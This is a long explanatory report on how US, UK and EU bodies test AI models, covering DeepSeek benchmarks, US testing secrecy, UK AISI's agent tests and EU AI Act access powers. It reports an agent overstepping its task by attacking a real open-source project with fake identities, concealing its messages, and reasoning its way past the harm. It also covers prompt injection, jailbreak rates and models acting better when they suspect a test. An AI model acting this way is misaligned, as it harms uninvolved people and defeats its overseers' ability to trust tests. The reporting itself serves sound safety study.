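An average lag hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-5, on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. It trailed Opus by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. CAISI's formula cannot represent this pattern, because it gives each model a single ability level across all kinds of task. CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well.

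CAISI also gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so the single hacking test counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. This weighting puts DeepSeek V4 nearly eight points behind Opus 4.6, compared with about five points in a plain average of the nine scores. Equal weights are reasonable for an agency concerned with national security, but a school that wanted a mathematics tutor would give mathematics more weight. DeepSeek's hacking score, which makes up a fifth of its total, is also among the least certain because CAISI estimated it from only some of the puzzles.

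The private tests are the evaluation's best feature, but they are also the hardest to check. DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Opus on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private one. DeepSeek may have trained on the public test or on very similar problems, or its model may be worse at rewriting whole programs. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing PortBench, which CAISI has promised to describe more fully.

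A tester can also put a model at a disadvantage by giving it too little time or unsuitable tools. In the software and hacking tests, CAISI limited how much text each model could read and write, and it used the same limits and supporting software for every model. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices. These choices affect the scores more than the comparison between models, unless one model needs more text than another to reach the same answer.

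CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, gave readers some reason to suspect it of favouring American companies. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results at 35 per cent lower cost.

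The 2026 evaluation was more favourable to DeepSeek on price. DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more across the seven. The agency made this a key finding, which suggests that it was not only trying to discredit a Chinese rival.

The 2025 evaluation also tested security, which the 2026 one did not report on. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American models. In the simulation, some of them sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

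These figures are for the model as DeepSeek supplied it. A bank that downloads the model can add filters, and a criminal can remove any protections it has. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. That result is harder to judge than the hacking scores, because someone in or working for the US government had to decide which answers were misleading.

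### A joint test of a Chinese model

In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute, UK AISI, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to make the weights public by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes evidently did not wait for the weights. UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. A joint result is more credible than one from CAISI alone because Britain has less at stake in competition between American and Chinese companies, though it is hardly neutral either.

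### The June order and the pause in public reports

The White House became much more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create two things.

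One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get them early so they can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

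The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also gives CAISI a small role, since the three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and share its findings within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, which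 neither confirmed nor denied the report.

If there was a pause, it was not total, since the results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out in July. If a pause covered only American models, the public would see CAISI's criticisms of foreign products but none of its findings about domestic ones.

### Two Anthropic models withdrawn

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version for general use, three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the controls to concern over technologies essential to national security and a disagreement about a possible jailbreak.

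The controls applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate approval. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

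CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. The article instead describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is right, the US government's most severe action against a commercial model was not based on its own specialists' tests.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticized the government for forcing Anthropic to cut off allied governments. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for provoking the government with "ridiculous fear mongering."

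OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also reached the public later than planned. At the government's request, the company released it only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies could no longer regard such requests as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The centre, a think tank critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI did not say that it had feared export controls, but it had an obvious reason to cooperate because its model was ready for sale.

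### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework provides for tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

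On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, had sued federal agencies for the documents. The government soon sent the organisation 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

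The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy leaves basic questions unanswered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute because it depends on American companies for access to unreleased models.

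### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy is necessary. The NSA has to keep its test questions out of training data, and some of them may rely on software flaws that only the NSA knows about. Detailed results could also be dangerous. If the government reported that a certain model can break into hospital networks, criminals would know which model to use and foreign spies would know which weights to steal. And if a company knew the exact score that makes a model "covered", it could adjust a model to score just below it. Companies also need to know that the government will protect their trade secrets, or they will stop volunteering their models.

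Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts much of this but still wants CAISI to publish its research. In a letter to two White House officials, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's role and warns that adversaries may steal American technology. But he argues that published evaluations help other researchers build better tests, and he credits CAISI's reports on DeepSeek with helping businesses avoid unsafe models.

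Other critics worry more about mistakes and abuse. Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outsider can then catch an error. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that under the present rules nobody could find out. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, adds that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process, which would let the public comment and the courts review the result.

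The security argument is strong for test questions and detailed findings about dangerous abilities, but much weaker for the rules. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, who can become a trusted partner, or how a company can appeal. NIST has for years published its procedures and every developer's results while keeping its face photographs secret.

In October 2026 the company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISSI, about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale published the overall results but keeps the questions hidden, which informs the public about the models' safeguards without revealing dangerous information. About 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have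 a harmful use.

Some testing methods are also public. On 24 November CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone with a task.

For tests that must stay classified, Liu proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. These centres do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to find technical errors than to resist political pressure. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

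### Bills to put testing into law

Congress could settle some of these disputes by giving the tests a legal basis. Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the June order contains most of what a workable system needs but should have made it compulsory.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, is more modest. It would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make CAISI harder for a later administration to abolish, but companies could still refuse its tests. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting business may conflict with safety.

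A draft of the Great American AI Act, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would go further by authorising $100 million for CAISI and having it license private auditors. The leading developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but would not have to follow its recommendations. In July the draft had little chance of passing as a whole in the current Congress, partly because most Democrats opposed a provision overriding state AI laws. The Center for American Progress also mentions two newer proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The center wants any law that lets a president restrict a model to require public disclosure and court review, neither of which Anthropic's customers got in June.

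## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models that can act and may suspect a test

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is Britain's counterpart to CAISI. The government founded it in November 2023 as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about a sixth of UK AISI's funding, which would put the British institute's budget at around $90 million a year.

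Developers voluntarily give the institute, which is not a regulator, access to unreleased models. It tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government. Companies let it switch off the filters that block help with cyberattacks, which they don't let their customers do. For an investigation in 2026, its researchers could also read the full chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers or acts) of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is more than black-box access, but it does not include the models' weights.

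### How to test an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The bank's chatbot would become an agent if it could close a customer's account as well as explain how to close one. A tester would then have to check what the agent did, because it could give a polite and accurate reply and still close an account by mistake.

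The institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on each task and which tools it has, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The model's commands run in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the tester's other systems. In June 2026 the institute began releasing more of the software behind its evaluations.

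The institute often tests hacking ability with a "capture the flag" exercise. It builds a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and hides a piece of data (the flag) in it. The agent has to break in and find the flag, which can take hundreds of steps. Scoring is easy because the agent either returns the flag or does not. Agents take a different route each time, so the institute repeats the exercise. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new range with an older one.

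The institute also measures how well safeguards withstand attacks by its own experts, who record how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts still broke every system they tested, and a team with more experience or better tools might be faster.

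All these tests measure what a model can do. The institute also wants to know what a model will do when it has a chance to misbehave, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls a much harder scientific problem. A single run in which a model finds the flag shows that it can, but a model that behaves well in 100 runs might still behave badly in the next, or in a situation the tester did not think of.

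### An agent attacks a real software project

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to be looking for a flag in a simulated network, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model had also created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a volunteer unconnected to the test, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

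The institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. So the agents had not escaped from anything. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Only general security monitoring caught it, because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

Agents went beyond their task in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended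 on people being careful.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not find the flag without going outside the task. The institute had also not told the agent to leave strangers alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic also considered the behaviour severe.

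The institute stresses that the public cannot use the models in the form it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into its public version, Fable 5.

The incident also undermined the statistical assumption that repeated test runs are independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Runs the tester had meant to keep separate were connected through the internet, so Mythos 5's rate of nine bad runs out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that it would misbehave in a fresh run.

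### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems earlier the same month, and other developers reported incidents of their own. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment. Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the British institute had done so on purpose. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the institute's experiment reasonable practice and approved of its decision to disclose the incident, but agreed that it should have had monitoring designed for the test from the start.

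Such an incident can go unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which makes those models' behaviour more excusable than that of Mythos 5 in the British test.

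### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, a tester could fix the problem by telling the model the truth. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for the institute.

An agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the software regularly has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed the misleading words, and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from this edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing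 the model did could reach anyone. In separate trials, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would hurt a real person.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 facts, it still continued the attack or preparations for it in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A bank could ask its agent whether it would ever move a customer's money without permission, get a perfect answer, and learn little about what the agent does halfway through a difficult job.

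Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked after answering that question correctly. But for three of them, the gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. It took a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent of its answers it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake world, though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for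 finishing tasks, but they could not check this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained it.

Both investigators had a stake in the findings, because the institute was examining a failure of its own test and Anthropic was examining a failure of its own model. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and the institute is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent testing organisation, for a separate review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the institute's count of nine runs and its account of the test conditions.

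### One hundred invented scenarios

A single incident might have been a freak result, so the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each one, the agent starts from a summary of failed attempts and could try to reach its target by attacking an outside software project. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the exercises several times and read their chains of thought to find out why they stopped when they did:

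| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent | Outside the task or harmful |
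| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 per cent | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. GPT-5.5 also sometimes developed and tested attacks without delivering them, which Opus 5.5 never did. The reasons a model writes in its chain of thought may not match the real causes of its behaviour, but the researchers say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought.

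Opus 4.8's measured rate is probably too low, because the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs. A score of zero in 300 runs also doesn't rule out rare attacks, since the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 100 even if the runs were independent.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or a greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's researchers do not rule out better training, but they cannot separate the two explanations because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested.

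### Realistic tests and safe tests

To find out what a hacker could do with a model, a tester has to give the model the resources a hacker would have, including internet access. An agent that needs to download a tool will look weaker than it is if it can't get online. But internet access also lets the agent harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. This danger grows with the model's ability, and the most capable models are also the ones that most need realistic tests.

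The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not review that judgement quickly enough. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests while they run, and designs them on the assumption that an agent may go beyond its task. Staff must justify internet access for each test and check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. The institute has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

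These precautions limit what testers can learn. If a monitor stops an agent at its first forbidden step, the tester doesn't find out how far the agent would have gone. A simulated internet lets the agent continue without harming anyone, but the agent may notice that the internet is fake. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs across the 100 scenarios, its chain of thought included a statement that the results of its commands were invented. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason.

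### Two kinds of suspicion

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The institute's researchers distinguish two forms of it. If a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and so look worse in the test than it is. It may also behave better than usual, and so look too good, if it concludes that someone is checking its behaviour.

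A model's statement that everything is simulated is a weak reason to discount its bad behaviour, though, because models also write this when it is false. Mythos 5 did so while dealing with a real maintainer. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 per cent of the real work that its own staff gave its models. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is fake.

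Testers can measure awareness by reading the chain of thought or by asking the model afterwards what the exercise was for, and the two methods can give very different results. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in its chain of thought in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The chain-of-thought figure may be too low, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. The figure from later questioning may be too high, because asking the question encourages the model to look for a hidden purpose.

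Anthropic can also examine its models' internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it had an AI investigator do this for each test transcript, and a second AI system scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal sign of test awareness was connected to a choice the model made. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. An outside tester could not repeat this measurement without white-box access.

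### The 96 per cent

In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

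In the October study, the researchers used another model, Opus 5, to read each chain of thought and mark the runs in which the tested model considered or stated that it was in an alignment evaluation. A passing remark such as "this could be a test" counted as much as a firm conclusion. If the institute counted the same way in December, 96 per cent is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility, and the share in which it was convinced could be much smaller. The result also depends on the scenarios, since a clumsy one will make almost any capable model suspicious. It therefore does not show how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in ordinary work.

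Still, a good score from such a model is hard to interpret. An agent might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test and break the rules half the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs, the tester will see it break the rules in only 2 per cent of them. If it is suspicious in 1 per cent of its real tasks, it will break the rules in almost 50 per cent of those. Only 20 of every 500 test runs would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

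Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this imaginary agent. A model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its written principles, under which the model may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences could be real. The 96 per cent figure measures suspicion, not its effect on behaviour. In the LessWrong post, cheema complains that Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 also gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

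A tester can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November experiment of this kind on Fable 5.2, the public sibling of Mythos 5.2. The task offered an obvious way to cheat, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. A model may also respond differently to an explicit announcement than to a suspicion it forms by itself.

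## The EU AI Act: the legal power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make developers open their general-purpose AI models to outside testing, and to fine any developer that refuses. The American and British institutes can test a secret model only if its developer agrees, and the EU's TEFs work only for companies that apply to them.

Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities check most finished AI products, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also supervises products whose seller made the underlying model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally supervise the bank's chatbot, which runs on a rented model.

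### Documents first, source code last

Suppose the bank also buys software that decides who gets a loan. The Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, while a chatbot that only answers questions usually isn't. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text as amended in 2026, the country's financial supervisor would normally oversee the loan software.

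The supervisor may see the developer's documentation and the datasets used to train, validate and test the software, as far as it needs them for its task. It might find, for example, that the developer had tested the software on very few applicants over 70.

Source code is harder to get. The supervisor has to give reasons, and it must need the code to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For example, it might begin with a black-box test, sending in pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If women got lower scores and neither the documents nor further tests showed why, it could ask for the code.

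This order protects trade secrets, but reading the code may reveal little about a system that learned from data. The program that runs a neural network can be short, and it looks much the same whatever the network has learned. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, which Article 74 does not mention. A supervisor could argue that "source code" includes the weights. The developer could reply that the Commission's rules for general-purpose models list code and weights separately.

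National authorities also have the general powers of EU product law. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them inspect a company without notice, buy a product under a cover identity, and take it apart. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to use these powers remotely. A developer who knows about a test could prepare a special version for it, but an official who applies for a loan under a false name tests the version that real customers face.

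The authorities have had little occasion to use these powers on high-risk systems, because the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the rules that became enforceable on 2 August 2026 were mainly those on transparency, banned practices and general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk uses such as lending and recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws apply from August 2028.

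### Laboratories for the authorities

A small country's supervisor may not have anyone who can test a neural network. Article 84 of the AI Act therefore requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", whose expertise would be available to all member states.

The main tasks of the EU's AI testing support structures come from Article 21(6) of Regulation 2019/1020, which lawmakers wrote for laboratories that test ordinary products. A support structure would test AI products at the request of an authority or the Commission, give independent technical and scientific advice, and develop new methods of analysis. It should work only for public bodies, according to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. Companies may pay a testing and experimentation facility (TEF) to test their robots, but a support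 structure would not have commercial clients to please.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any structure by early December 2026. It has given a pilot project €1.5 million, less than one per cent of the budget of the four TEF networks. The project is to try out tests on some AI systems and produce a set of procedures and tools, training material for national officials, and recommendations for a permanent facility. DevelopmentAid's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), a page last updated in May 2025, lists the grant as awarded but does not name the winner. If the 24-month project began around then, it will end about half a year before the first requirements for high-risk systems apply.

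The Commission's Joint Research Centre is an obvious candidate. It was the only EU body allowed to join the pilot, and Regulation 2019/1020 allows the Commission to designate one of its own laboratories or a public laboratory in a member state.

Until then, national authorities depend largely on their own staff and equipment. The Act requires these to be adequate, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Governance*. Rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, let authorities ask for help from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Authorities can also propose joint investigations with other countries or the Commission if a type of high-risk system poses a serious risk in at least two member states.

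A national authority may also need information about a model that the product's seller has only rented. Under the Act's original wording, reproduced in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*, an authority that could not get this information could ask the AI Office, which had to supply whatever information the Office considered relevant within 30 days. According to the *Complete legal library*, the 2026 amendments added Articles 75a to 75d, on the AI Office's own powers over AI products.

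### Opening a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model for two reasons. The first is to check whether the developer is obeying the Act when the documents it has supplied are not enough to tell. The second is to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to health, safety, security or rights from the most capable models. A warning from the Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel can issue one by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

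Before demanding access, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. It may also talk to the developer first about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The demand must include its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific:

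| What the Commission can demand | What a tester could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| API access | Send in questions and study the replies |
| Model weights | Train the model further to reveal abilities that its safeguards hide |
| Power to inspect and change the system's state while it runs | Look for internal signs that the model suspects a test |
| Source code | Find filters or hidden instructions written into the software |
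| Access to the computers that host the model | Check whether the tested model is the one customers use |

The Commission may demand as much access as any employee has, or more, but the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can also specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. It can inspect the hosting computers if it doubts that the developer has obeyed. By contrast, if NIST sends hidden questions to a developer's servers, it has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

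The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas a vendor of encryption software picks its own laboratory.

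The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. A bank choosing between two models might therefore learn nothing from a test that went deeper than any public benchmark.

### Fines and emergency orders

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million.

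Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time the case spends in court.

For a developer that depends on European customers, losing the market could be worse than a fine. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings. The US government achieved something similar in June 2026 by using export controls against Anthropic, but the EU's grounds and procedure are public.

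### The first requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

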